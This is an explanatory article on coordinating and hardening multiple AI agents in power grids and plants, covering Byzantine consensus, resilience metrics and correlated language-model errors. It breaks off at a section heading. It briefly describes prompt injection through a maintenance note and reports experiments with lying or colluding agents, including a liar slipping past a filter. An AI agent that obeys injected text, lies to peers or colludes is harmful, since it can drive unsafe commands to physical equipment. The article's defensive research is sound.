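# Orchestrating several AI agents in cyber-physical systems, and making them resilient

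## Agents, orchestration and resilience in physical infrastructure

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that networked computers measure and control, such as a power grid, a gas plant or a fleet of warehouse robots. Engineers call the hardware and software that do this operational technology (OT), to distinguish it from office computing. NIST, the US standards institute, also counts building automation and transport systems as OT. Most OT runs on fixed control rules under human supervision. Operators and researchers have begun to add agents, software that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions towards a goal without step-by-step instruction. Once several agents can act on the same equipment, the system needs an orchestration layer, or orchestrator, to divide the work among them, pass information between them, settle conflicts and decide which commands to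 let through.

Grids and plants also have to keep working when parts of them break or are attacked. Resilience is the ability to maintain a minimum acceptable level of service during disturbances, including unforeseen and malicious ones, and to recover afterwards. Agents can strengthen or weaken it. An orchestrator can route power around a damaged line within minutes, but it can also send one wrong value to every device it controls.

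### One overload, from measurement to command

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a transformer with a 400 kW limit feeds about 200 homes with rooftop solar panels, car chargers and a shared battery. A forecasting agent predicts the load, a battery agent sets the rate of charge or discharge, and a switching agent can move a group of homes to a neighbouring line by operating two switches. An orchestrator coordinates all three agents.

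Early on a winter evening the load reaches 460 kW. A sensor at the transformer registers the rise, a small computer beside it passes the reading on, and a few seconds later the excess of 60 kW appears in the control-room software, where the agents can read it. Transformers heat up slowly, so this one can carry the excess for a while, but not all evening. The forecasting agent predicts that the peak will last an hour, for a total excess of 60 kWh. The battery agent reports that the battery can deliver up to 80 kW but holds only 40 kWh above its reserve, so it could cover the excess alone for 40 minutes. The switching agent reports that it can move 35 kW of load to the neighbouring line, which has 50 kW of spare capacity. The move will take five minutes because a human operator has to approve it, and without the battery it would leave 25 kW of excess.

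So the orchestrator combines the two. The battery delivers 60 kW for the first five minutes and 25 kW for the remaining 55, which uses about 28 of its 40 kWh. Before sending any command, the orchestrator checks that the rearranged network would stay within its limits by running a power-flow calculation, which works out the voltages and currents in a grid for a given pattern of supply and demand. It then sends a setpoint (a target value) to the battery's controller and two switching commands to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that runs fixed control logic next to the equipment. The PLC can still block the switching commands. For example, its logic may forbid closing a switch while the voltages on the two sides differ too much, and no higher-level command can override that rule.

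The plan depends on an accurate forecast. If the peak lasts two hours instead of one, the battery reaches its reserve after about an hour and a half and the overload returns. If nothing else relieves it, a protective relay disconnects the transformer, which prevents damage to it but cuts power to the homes. Chemical and gas plants have a more extensive version of this last line of defence, called a safety instrumented system. This is separate protective equipment that brings a process to a safe state when it crosses a limit.

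*A Composable Method for Real-Time Control of Active Distribution Networks* (Bernstein, Reyes-Chamorro and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar scheme that runs at much shorter intervals. A "grid agent" leads a set of "resource agents", each responsible for a battery, a solar installation or a load. The grid agent receives measurements every 20 milliseconds. Every 100 milliseconds, each resource agent advertises the range of active and reactive power its device could take next (reactive power is the back-and-forth flow that affects voltage but delivers no net energy). It also sends a "virtual cost" for each point in that range and a "belief function", which gives the values the device might actually reach in response to a particular request. A battery's belief function returns almost exactly the requested value, while a solar farm's returns a wide set because a cloud may pass. The grid agent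 uses this information to compute and send setpoints, and the next round of advertisements also serves as confirmation.

A battery agent never reports its state of charge to the grid agent. When the battery is nearly full, the battery agent assigns a negative cost to discharging and a positive cost to charging, which is all the grid agent needs. Because resource agents leave out such device-specific details, the same grid-agent program can run any grid, and a whole grid can appear to the level above as a single device.

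### Levels and time scales

The overload reading travelled up from a sensor to the agents, and the commands travelled back down. Engineers usually describe that route with the Purdue model, which sorts industrial equipment into levels from the physical process up to the business network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, lists the equipment at each level. The OPC Foundation's *ISA-95* page, which summarises a related industrial standard, gives the timescale for each level. CISA puts PLCs at level 1 and the OPC Foundation page puts them at level 2, so the levels below use CISA's numbering, with times matched by equipment.

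| Level | Equipment | Typical time scale | In the overload example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Continuous, with the process | Current sensor, switches |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Fractions of a second | PLC at the switches, battery controller |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), distributed control systems, operator screens | Fractions of a second to minutes | Control-room display of the 60 kW excess |
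| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems, databases of past measurements | Seconds to days | Forecasting agent, orchestrator |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Planning, purchasing and other office systems | Days to months | Deciding whether to buy a larger transformer |

Power grids have their own ladder, which shows why the separation matters. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026) describes what follows the sudden loss of a large generator on a transmission network. The spinning mass of the remaining generators immediately gives up energy and slows, so the grid's frequency begins to fall. Over the next few seconds, primary control at each generator stops the fall, but the frequency remains somewhat below normal. Secondary control then adjusts the generators' setpoints over tens of seconds to minutes to restore the normal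 frequency. Redispatch, which aims to meet demand at the lowest cost, is slower still. *A multilayer, multi-timescale model approach for economic and frequency control* (2020) places it on a scale of quarter-hours.

Each layer is much slower than the one below it, so its designers can assume that the lower layer has already settled, and the lower layer's designers can treat commands from above as constant. Stability, frequency and cost can then be handled as separate problems. An orchestrator that takes ten seconds to answer can choose setpoints, but it is too slow to steady a falling frequency. *Digital Guardians* (Bagchi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a survey of resilience in cyber-physical systems, makes the same point about cars, where roadside computers may help with perception and planning, but only an onboard computer can respond within the milliseconds that steering and braking require.

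However, the assumption that control layers operate on separate time scales is weakening. Batteries and solar panels connect to the grid through inverters, power-electronic devices that respond much faster than turbines. Dall'Anese and colleagues discuss controllers that would use this speed by merging layers, provided that the design model includes the fast physical dynamics that engineers could ignore when the time scales were separate. An agent that issues commands faster than the layer below it can settle is no longer protected by that separation.

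### Three kinds of agent

The battery agent in the example could take several forms, and they fail differently.

It could be a rule-based software agent. An engineer writes a rule such as "if the transformer exceeds its limit and the battery is above its reserve, discharge by the amount of the excess". The rules can be elaborate (those of Bernstein and colleagues include solving an optimisation problem every tenth of a second), but a person can read them and predict what the agent will do. The agent's weakness is handling situations that no rule covers.

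The agent could be a learned controller, whose control rule comes from training, usually by reinforcement learning. The controller tries out discharge schedules, generally in a simulator, and receives a score that falls with every overload and every bit of battery wear. The training procedure then adjusts the controller's numerical weights to make higher-scoring actions more likely. Once trained, the controller quickly maps measurements directly to setpoints. Controllers of this kind help to run Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. A learned controller can pick up interactions that an engineer would struggle to write down. But nobody can read its rule off the weights, and good behaviour in training is weak evidence of how it will behave in conditions that training left out. CISA lists this problem under "model drift", where a model that was accurate may stop being so when the production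 process changes. A common precaution is runtime assurance, which checks each command during operation and replaces an unsafe one with the command of a simpler, trusted controller.

The agent could also be a language-model agent, which makes decisions using a large language model that can call tools. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) divides such an agent into a reasoning core (the model), a memory that lasts between tasks, interfaces to tools, a human who can intervene, and the environment that the tools act on. The model reads a request and the recent observations, produces a tool call, receives the result as more text, and continues until it has an answer. This makes the agent far more flexible than the other two kinds of agent. It can read an outage report, look up the relevant clause in a grid code and start a simulation from one request in ordinary language.

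In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) explain that language models are trained to predict the next piece of text, and nothing in that objective enforces the laws of circuits or the limits of a power transformer. A wrong voltage appears in the same confident format as a right one. They propose that a number should reach the operator only if a trusted solver computed it and it then passed a separate check. They also distinguish "read tools", which fetch or calculate, from "write tools", which send a control command or submit a market bid, and argue that write tools should run only after simulation, rule checks or human approval.

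*Grid-Orch* (2026) leaves all the physics to OpenDSS, an established simulator of distribution grids, and has a language model choose among 36 tools built on it. In the reported validation cases, the results matched those from direct scripting, as expected, because both routes used the same network models and solvers. This confirms the arithmetic but does not show whether the language model chose the right analysis to run. The evidence for that ability is more modest. An agent that Rojas and colleagues built to correct grids after the loss of a component repaired 17 of 39 cases.

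Unlike the other agents, language-model agents take instructions and data through the same channel, as text. This also makes them vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in the agent's input, for example in a maintenance note, and the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction.

One system can combine these kinds of agent. A language model might serve as the orchestrator, call on a learned controller for the battery and send switching commands to a PLC whose logic has not changed in fifteen years. CISA describes predictive models as typical of levels 0 to 3 and language models as typical of the business levels, so a language-model orchestrator at level 3 departs from common practice.

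### Four ways to coordinate them

With a central orchestrator, every agent reports to one coordinator, which issues or approves every command. The overload example works this way, as do many language-model systems, including Grid-Agent, in which one agent checks another's plan before the system acts. Conflicts are easy to settle because one program receives all the proposals. But the system then depends on that program, its communication links and its data about the grid. If the transformer reading is wrong, every command based on it will be wrong too, and in a consistent way. Rojas and colleagues also object that coordination takes time and effort, and that a single agent is simpler and more robust when the stages of a job do not need separate expertise.

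A hierarchy divides decisions among levels of agents. In the scheme of Bernstein and colleagues, the agent for a neighbourhood grid directs its batteries and loads while following the agent of the larger grid above. In the language-model version, a controller splits a task and assigns the parts to worker agents. For example, Rojas and colleagues describe checking whether a grid would survive the loss of any single line, with one worker for each line. Hierarchies scale well because no agent needs to see everything. However, they depend on the summaries passed upwards being accurate and sufficiently complete, and on the task splitting into independent parts. Two workers may each find a repair that is safe on its own, but both repairs may use the same spare capacity on the same line.

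In peer-to-peer agreement, which has no leader, each agent exchanges values with its neighbours and adjusts its own until the group converges. Suppose three agents in a row start with estimates of the excess load of 50, 60 and 70 kW, and in each round every agent averages its own number with those of its immediate neighbours. After one round they hold 55, 60 and 65 kW, and after two, 57.5, 60 and 62.5 kW. The process has no coordinator whose failure could stop it, but it needs a communication network that stays connected, enough rounds before the deadline, and agents that follow the procedure. The hardest case is a Byzantine agent, which may behave arbitrarily and can even send different false messages to different receivers. For example, the middle agent could report 0 kW to one neighbour and 200 kW to the other.

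Agents can coordinate by bidding for tasks. Someone announces a job, such as "35 kW of relief for 55 minutes", each agent able to do it submits a price, and the lowest bid wins. The classic form is the contract net protocol, published by the computer scientist Reid Smith in 1980. Bidding suits robot fleets and groups of batteries with different owners, where no coordinator knows what each job would cost each participant. Prices have to be comparable and roughly truthful, though, and a winner must reserve the capacity it has promised, because a battery that wins two auctions with the same 40 kWh will fail one of its customers. An auction can also end with no bids, in which case the system needs another way to deal with the overload.

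Real designs combine features of these structures. The virtual costs in the scheme of Bernstein and colleagues are much like bids, except that the leader defines the rules and no money changes hands. All four structures are exposed to common-mode failure, in which one shared cause makes several components fail at once. For example, ten agents that rely on the same language model or the same weather forecast may all give the same wrong answer.

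### A short history

Industrial multi-agent systems go back to the 1990s, when the European project ARCHON joined separate expert systems into cooperating agents and applied them to managing part of Spain's electricity network. *Incorporating Multi-Agent Systems Technology in Power and Energy Systems of Bangladesh* (2022) credits a working group of the IEEE Power and Energy Society with later giving the field a common direction. The paper lists applications ranging from protection, which acts within milliseconds, to planning over a decade or more. Much of the early software diagnosed faults and monitored the condition of equipment. It was harder to build agents that responded fast enough to control a grid directly. Bernstein and colleagues reviewed agent designs for small grids in 2014 and found that several optimised cost without accounting for voltage limits or congested lines. They criticised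 one for omitting the sub-second constraints of real-time control. Power researchers began working seriously with language models in 2023. They first tested what the models could do unaided, and later systems used the models to orchestrate solvers that engineers already trusted. These newer agents handle a much broader range of language than the earlier ones but respond much more slowly.

### Faults, attacks and resilience

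Suppose the transformer's sensor sticks at 380 kW, so no alarm sounds, no agent acts, and the relay eventually disconnects 200 homes. The stuck sensor is a fault, which is an unintentional defect or breakdown. If an intruder deliberately feeds the value 380 into the network, that is an attack. The blackout is a failure, the loss of service that either can cause. Bagchi and colleagues call faults, attacks and environmental disruptions "perturbations".

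The difference between faults and attacks matters to designers because redundancy calculations usually assume that components fail independently. If two sensors each fail on one day in a hundred, both fail on one day in ten thousand. But an intruder with the password to both can falsify them on the same afternoon. *Resilient Control Systems* (Rieger, Gertman and McQueen, 2009) argues that statistical methods fail altogether for attacks, since attackers differ in their aims and methods. An attacker can also learn how a control system responds, because its responses are predictable.

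Robustness means keeping performance within limits under the disturbances that the design foresaw. For example, a battery sized for a one-hour peak is robust to one-hour peaks. Resilience also covers unforeseen disturbances. Rieger and colleagues rejected two earlier definitions of a resilient control system, one because it covered tolerating fluctuations but left out malicious actors, and the other because it covered only restoring control under attack. Their own definition requires the system to maintain both "state awareness" and "an accepted level of operational normalcy" under any disturbance, including unexpected and malicious threats.

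"State awareness" is the less obvious half of the definition. Their example is a surge tank, which evens out the flow between two chemical processes. While the level stays between empty and full, the downstream process is unaffected. Once the tank empties or overflows, it no longer protects that process. The battery in the overload example plays the same role for energy, and with 40 kWh to spare it can absorb a 60 kW excess for 40 minutes. Every resilient system has such a limit, and the operators (or the agents) need to know how close it is while they can still act. A system that keeps supplying power while its instruments display false values would satisfy the second half of the definition but not the first.

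In *Agent-based Cyber Control Strategy Design for Resilient Control Systems*, Rieger, Zhu and Başar (2012) distinguish resilient control from ordinary dependable computing. They write that dependable computing counts malicious faults as a cause of failure but does not follow the consequences into the physical process. For example, a server can restart after a crash and carry on, but the restart does not restore a batch of chemicals that overheated in the meantime.

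More recent definitions of resilience are broader. In *Continuous Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems of Systems*, Vogel and Langendörfer (2025) want a resilient system to react to specified and unspecified disturbances and to prepare for future ones. They list anticipation, resistance, recovery, error analysis and adaptation as goals, and criticise existing frameworks for leaving adaptation to reviews after an incident. They propose a coordination layer that switches countermeasures on and off during operation, in effect an orchestrator for defence. Bagchi and colleagues expect that a system will rarely return to full function after a disturbance outside its design assumptions, so they would design for a "just good enough" state that keeps the critical functions available. Engineers call a planned move to such a reduced but safe level of service, when parts of the system are lost, graceful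 degradation.

### Measuring resilience

How resilient a system appears in a given disturbance depends on the measure used, which usually starts from a performance curve. The curve Q(t) is the service delivered at time t as a share of full service, for example the fraction of demand that a grid supplies. Q is 1 before the disturbance, then drops, stays low for a while and recovers. The area between the curve and full service, ∫ (1 − Q(t)) dt, gives the loss in hours of full service.

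In a hypothetical deep outage, service falls to 60% for 2 hours and then recovers in a straight line over 4 hours. The flat part loses 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 full-service hours and the recovery, a triangle, loses ½ × 0.4 × 4 = 0.8, so the total is 1.6. In a shallow outage, service drops to 90%, stays there for 20 hours and then returns to full at once, which loses 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 full-service hours. The community in this example needs at least 80% service at all times, perhaps because the water pumps stop below that level.

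| Measure | Deep outage | Shallow outage |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss, in full-service hours | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Lowest service | 60% | 90% |
| Time below the 80% minimum | 4 hours | None |
| Time until full service returns | 6 hours | 20 hours |

The deep outage spends 4 hours below the minimum because the recovery takes 2 hours to climb from 60% to 80%. The system with the deep outage did better on total loss and speed of recovery, while the system with the shallow outage did better on depth and time below the minimum. Only the system with the shallow outage passed under a definition that requires an acceptable minimum of service, such as the one from Rieger and colleagues. If the minimum were lowered to 50%, both systems would pass, and the one with the deep outage would again do better on total loss.

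An average can also hide who bears the loss. A grid at 90% may have slightly reduced power to every building or cut off a tenth of its customers, possibly including the hospital. Weighting the curve by the importance of each load helps, but someone has to choose the weights. These choices directly affect what an orchestrator does. Given the same measurements, and with every agent working correctly, an orchestrator that minimises total loss would pick the deep, short cut in this example, while one with a hard floor of 80% would pick the long, shallow one.

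## Theory: agreement when some agents fail or lie

A single orchestrator is also a single point of failure and attack, so designers sometimes split its work among several controllers or run several copies of it. The controllers then have to agree on the numbers they act on. Suppose three battery agents share the 60 kW excess from the transformer example, with no orchestrator above them, and each discharges a third of its own estimate of the excess. If all three estimates are 60 kW, each battery delivers 20 kW and the overload is gone. If a faulty neighbour sends 0 to one agent and 200 to another, while the third still has the correct figure, the batteries deliver 0, 67 and 20 kW, which is 27 kW too much in total. Robots moving in formation need a common heading for the same reason. Copies of an orchestrator need the same sensor readings, or they will issue different commands even when all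 of them work correctly.

Computer scientists have studied this problem since about 1980, and much of the evidence is theorems. A theorem covers every network and every lie that fits its assumptions, which no simulation can do, but it gives no guarantee when an assumption fails.

### Averaging, and the agent that never moves

The simplest procedure is the repeated averaging of peer-to-peer agreement, now with a weight on each value:

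x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

Here x_i(t) is agent i's value after t rounds, the sum runs over agent i and its neighbours, and the weights w_ij are positive and add up to 1. If every agent follows the rule and at least one agent's value can reach all the others, directly or through other agents, the values converge.

Suppose five agents all hear each other. Four are honest and start at 10, 11, 12 and 13, while the fifth reports 50 in every round, whatever it receives. If each honest agent averages all five values with equal weights, it holds 19.2 after one round, 25.4 after two and about 45.9 after ten. The honest average starts at 11.5, which is 38.5 below the fifth agent's value. This gap shrinks by a fifth each round, so it is 38.5 × 0.8^t after t rounds, and the honest agents converge to 50. Comparing the four honest agents with each other would not reveal the problem, because they hold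 identical values from the first round on.

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) note in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* that one agent can bring a whole network to an arbitrary value by holding its own value constant. A sensor stuck at 50 has the same effect, so this can happen without an intruder.

### The Byzantine generals bound

Agreement becomes harder when the faulty agent can send different values to different neighbours. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as a military story. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent. In a control system, the commander might be a sensor unit and the lieutenants the controllers that read it.

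Three agents cannot do this if one is a traitor. Suppose lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, while lieutenant 2 claims to have heard "retreat". If lieutenant 2 is lying, lieutenant 1 must attack. If the commander is the traitor and sent two different orders, lieutenant 1 sees exactly the same messages, so it must attack then too. But in that case lieutenant 2 must retreat by the same reasoning, and the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

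This small case implies that a group needs at least 3F + 1 members to tolerate F traitors. If some procedure let 3F agents tolerate F traitors, three agents could each simulate F of those 3F agents and so tolerate one traitor, which is impossible. Requiring only approximate agreement does not lower this minimum.

The problem can be solved with four agents and one traitor. The commander sends its value to the three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what it received to the other two, and each then takes the majority of the three values it holds. A lying lieutenant can corrupt only one of the three values that each other lieutenant holds, so the majority is still the commander's value. A lying commander can send three different values, but the lieutenants still agree because they all end up with the same three values and apply the same rule, including the same default order if there is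 no majority.

This protection requires far more messages in larger groups. Tolerating F traitors takes F + 1 rounds of messages, and the number of messages for a single value grows as (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − F − 1), where n is the size of the group. This product is 6 for four agents with one traitor, 120 for seven with two, and 3,024 for ten with three.

The procedure also assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can tell when a message is missing. Real links fail, and Lamport and colleagues count a broken link as one of the F failures. Detecting a missing message requires a time-out, which requires a known maximum delay and closely synchronised clocks. If an agent usually replies in two seconds but sometimes takes a minute, the designer must either make every round wait a minute or count a slow honest agent as faulty.

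If nobody can forge or alter a loyal agent's signed messages, the loyal agents can reach agreement despite any number of traitors, and three agents can cope with one. If a commander signs both "attack" and "retreat", the lieutenants can tell it is a traitor by comparing the two orders. The procedure still needs F + 1 rounds and time-outs. A signature also proves only who sent a value, so if a broken sensor signs a false reading, every controller will agree on it.

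### Discarding the extremes

These procedures need either direct links between all agents or knowledge of routes across the network, and a large grid or robot fleet may have neither. LeBlanc, Zhang, Koutsoukos and Sundaram proposed a rule that uses only what an agent hears from its neighbours. They called it W-MSR, for weighted mean-subsequence-reduced. In each round, an agent does the following:

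1. It sorts the values received from its neighbours.
2. Among the values above its own, it discards the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the F smallest of the values below its own.
3. It averages what is left together with its own value, which it never discards.

With F = 1, the five agents from before now fare much better:

| Honest agent's value | Discards | Averages | New value |
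|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 10, 11, 12, 13 | 11.5 |
| 11 | 50 and 10 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 |
| 12 | 50 and 10 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 |
| 13 | 50 and 10 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 |

In the next round, the agent at 11.5 moves to 11.875 while the others don't move, and the group settles at 12. Reporting 5,000 would not have given the liar any more influence on the result.

The liar still moved the result away from the honest average of 11.5. Because the false 50 used up the discard at the top, most agents discarded an honest 10 at the bottom and kept the honest 13. A liar reporting 0 would have brought the group to 11 instead. So W-MSR limits a liar's influence without removing it. In a 14-agent simulation by LeBlanc and colleagues, the liar could still steer the group to any value within the range of the honest starting values by starting at that value and never changing it. This hardly matters if honest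 readings of the same load differ by 3 kW, but it matters more if the agents start from widely different proposals, only some of which are sensible.

On any network, the rule guarantees that honest values never leave the range in which they started, provided that no honest agent has more than F bad neighbours. A false value above every honest one could survive the sorting only if the agent had already discarded F values at least as large. Those values would also have to be false, so the agent would have F + 1 bad neighbours.

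### How well connected the network must be

Agents can stay in range without ever agreeing. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight agents in two groups of four, where each agent hears everyone in its own group and exactly two members of the other. Suppose one group starts at 10 and the other at 20, with F = 2. An agent at 10 receives two values above its own, both 20, and discards them. An agent at 20 likewise discards the two 10s it receives, so no agent ever changes its value, even though all eight are honest.

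This network is well connected by the usual measure, because splitting it would require removing five agents. Algorithms that use routes across the network could tolerate two liars here if each liar sends everyone the same message. W-MSR fails even without a liar because its agents use only their direct neighbours' values, and no agent has enough neighbours on the other side.

The condition that W-MSR needs is called robustness. In words: pick any two separate groups of agents, and enough of their members must hear at least F + 1 agents outside their own group. An agent discards at most F values on either side of its own, so with F + 1 outside voices at least one gets through. In symbols, let V_i be the set of neighbours that agent i hears, and for a group S let

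X(S) = { i in S : |V_i \ S| ≥ F + 1 }

be the members that hear at least F + 1 outsiders. The network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust if, for every two non-empty groups S₁ and S₂ with no member in common, at least one of these holds: X(S₁) = S₁, or X(S₂) = S₂, or |X(S₁)| + |X(S₂)| ≥ F + 1. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that with at most F liars, each sending the same value to all its neighbours, W-MSR reaches agreement whatever the starting values if and only if the network has this property.

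Byzantine agents can tell different neighbours different things, so for them the condition applies only to the links among honest agents. For every two separate groups of honest agents, at least one group must contain a member that hears from F + 1 or more honest agents outside that group. In a fully connected network, both conditions depend only on the number of agents. W-MSR then needs at least 2F + 1 agents if liars must tell everyone the same thing, and at least 3F + 1 if they need not, which is the generals' bound. The five agents in the example could have withstood two liars that told everyone the same thing, but only one Byzantine agent.

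*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) describes the need for extra links as a trade-off for a rule that takes agents little computation. Checking the condition, however, takes a lot of computation. LeBlanc and colleagues knew of no efficient test, and even 14 agents form about 2.4 million pairs of groups to check. Building a robust network is easier than recognising one. A designer can start from a small robust core and give each new agent links from at least 2F + 1 existing members.

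Moving agents make this harder. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) points out that a robot at the edge of a team may have so few neighbours that it discards every value it receives, so the filter blocks agreement even when no robot is faulty. The network need not be robust at every instant, as long as it becomes robust repeatedly, with a limit on the time between. In the 14-agent simulation, random link losses in nine rounds out of ten slowed agreement but did not prevent it.

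### Do language-model agents reach agreement?

The theorems assume that honest agents follow the update rule exactly. A language-model agent reads its neighbours' proposals as text and writes back a number, but that number is not guaranteed to be an average.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested this with two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, the agents saw each other's proposals and short justifications, made new proposals and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if two thirds voted to stop within 50 rounds and all honest agents then held the same number, which had to be one of the honest agents' starting numbers. Although no agent had a reason to prefer one number over another and none was Byzantine, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs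 and the smaller one in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Mentioning in the prompt that Byzantine agents might exist lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones, success fell further, mostly because the groups ran out of time and rarely because they settled on a bad value. The stopping rule explains part of this. It requires a two-thirds vote, so if four of the twelve agents are Byzantine and refuse to stop, all eight honest agents must vote to stop. Whether a stalled vote is better or worse than a wrong one may depend on the physical process, since a decision about the transformer can wait a few minutes but the response to a falling grid frequency cannot. The Byzantine agents in this experiment had to send everyone the same message, which made the setting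 easier than the one Lamport and colleagues analysed.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) applies the classical filter in ordinary code, which removes the B largest and B smallest proposals before an honest agent sees them, where B is the number of Byzantine agents. In the experiments, 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, again chose whole numbers from 0 to 50. With 15 honest agents, up to seven Byzantine ones fall within the 3F + 1 bound. Without the filter, agreement often failed well within that bound, and in smaller trials, allowing 30 rounds instead of 10 did not fix this. With the filter, agreement rose to about 100%.

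The filter also helped when it removed more values than necessary. With no Byzantine agents present, the agents reached agreement in all ten trials when the filter removed the six highest and six lowest values, compared with six of ten trials without the filter. This is probably because the remaining values are close together, which leaves less room for disagreement. On a less connected but still dense network, the agents already did well without the filter, and it added little.

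The attacks in these results were easy to filter, because the Byzantine agents did not know about the filter and pushed towards 0 or 50, the extremes it removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a liar proposing values inside the honest range could get past it. Both experiments also used small models, and the much larger ones available in 2026 may follow such a procedure more reliably. When agents only need to agree on a single number, though, there is little reason to rely on the model, because a few lines of code can run W-MSR exactly and keep its guarantee.

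Plans are harder to agree on, because a list of switching steps has no largest or smallest value to discard. Evaluator agents can score the proposals instead. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) tests such a design against evaluators that collude by giving full marks to proposals from Byzantine agents and zero to honest ones. With this design, someone also has to limit the number of liars among the evaluators.

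### When faults share a cause

Every result so far requires the designer to choose a number F. Choosing F = 1 is reasonable if two simultaneous faults are rare. But if all five agents run the same buggy software, F is 5 when the bug is triggered, and neither W-MSR nor signatures will help.

A majority vote is less reliable when the voters' errors share a cause. Suppose three voters each give a wrong yes-or-no answer with probability 0.1. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%. Now suppose about half of each voter's error rate comes from a shared cause, which makes all three wrong with probability 0.05. Otherwise, each errs independently with probability 0.05, and the majority is wrong with probability 0.00725. The majority's total error rate is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00725, or about 5.7%. This is twice the rate with independent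 errors, even though each voter is about as accurate as before.

Adding voters does not fix this. A majority of nine independent voters would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time, but nine voters with the shared cause still fail 5.0% of the time, because the vote fails at least as often as the shared cause occurs.

Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of voters. If k voters have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

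k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the three-voter example ρ is about 0.49, so the three are worth about one and a half. As k grows, the figure approaches 1/ρ and stops there.

### How far the errors of language models overlap

An obvious precaution is to build the agents on models from different companies. Since 2025, several groups have measured whether this makes the agents independent.

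Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On a leaderboard of 71 models with four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they did so 42% of the time, where random choice would give 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture gave the same wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they shared neither, which makes it harder to find voters that are both accurate and independent. Some pairs agreed for no visible reason. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, with no publicly stated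 link between them.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A simulation of independent voters with the same individual error patterns predicted about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

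Some questions are hard for everyone, which by itself would make errors coincide. Kohli controlled for how much human annotators disagreed on each item, and found that this explained between 7% and 14% of the shortfall on the main dataset. Item difficulty explained more of the shortfall on two other datasets, but at most about a third.

Forecasting may be the closest match to what a grid agent does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At the average correlation of 0.77, three such forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. A battery plan based on the average of three model forecasts would therefore be little safer than a plan based on one.

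The overlap appeared in all three studies, but none of the tests involved a power grid or a plant, where its size could differ. An engineer who assumes independence for switching decisions would still need some evidence for that assumption.

### What diversity can and cannot do

Mixing models can still help, because a vote protects against picking a poor model by accident, and models can differ widely. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 recent models on multiple-choice questions and found accuracies from 57.7% to 90.5%. An operator who does not know which model is best for a particular plant may do better using a panel of models than guessing which one to use.

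A panel helps much less when most of its members share the same wrong answer. Kohli tried weighting votes by accuracy and also tried a standard statistical method for estimating each voter's reliability. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct answers. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges of other models' answers, tested all ten possible three-member juries from its five best judges. The best jury beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points, and debate among the judges never beat its strongest participant. A jury chosen so that its members' errors offset each other might do better, but choosing it would require knowing in advance which cases each member gets wrong.

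Methods that work differently are more likely to fail independently than models trained on similar text. A power-flow calculation does not repeat a language model's misreading of a maintenance note, because it does not use the note. Both can still rely on the same false sensor reading or outdated network map, so a designer has to examine each method's inputs as well as how it computes its result.

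Disagreement within a panel remains useful as a warning. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time; otherwise, the majority was right about 63% of the time. An orchestrator could sensibly hold back a command when its agents disagree. Unanimity is a weaker reason to proceed, since about one unanimous answer in eleven was wrong. A command that all nine agents approve still needs a check against the physics of the grid.

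## Theory: corrupted measurements, delay and conflicting controllers

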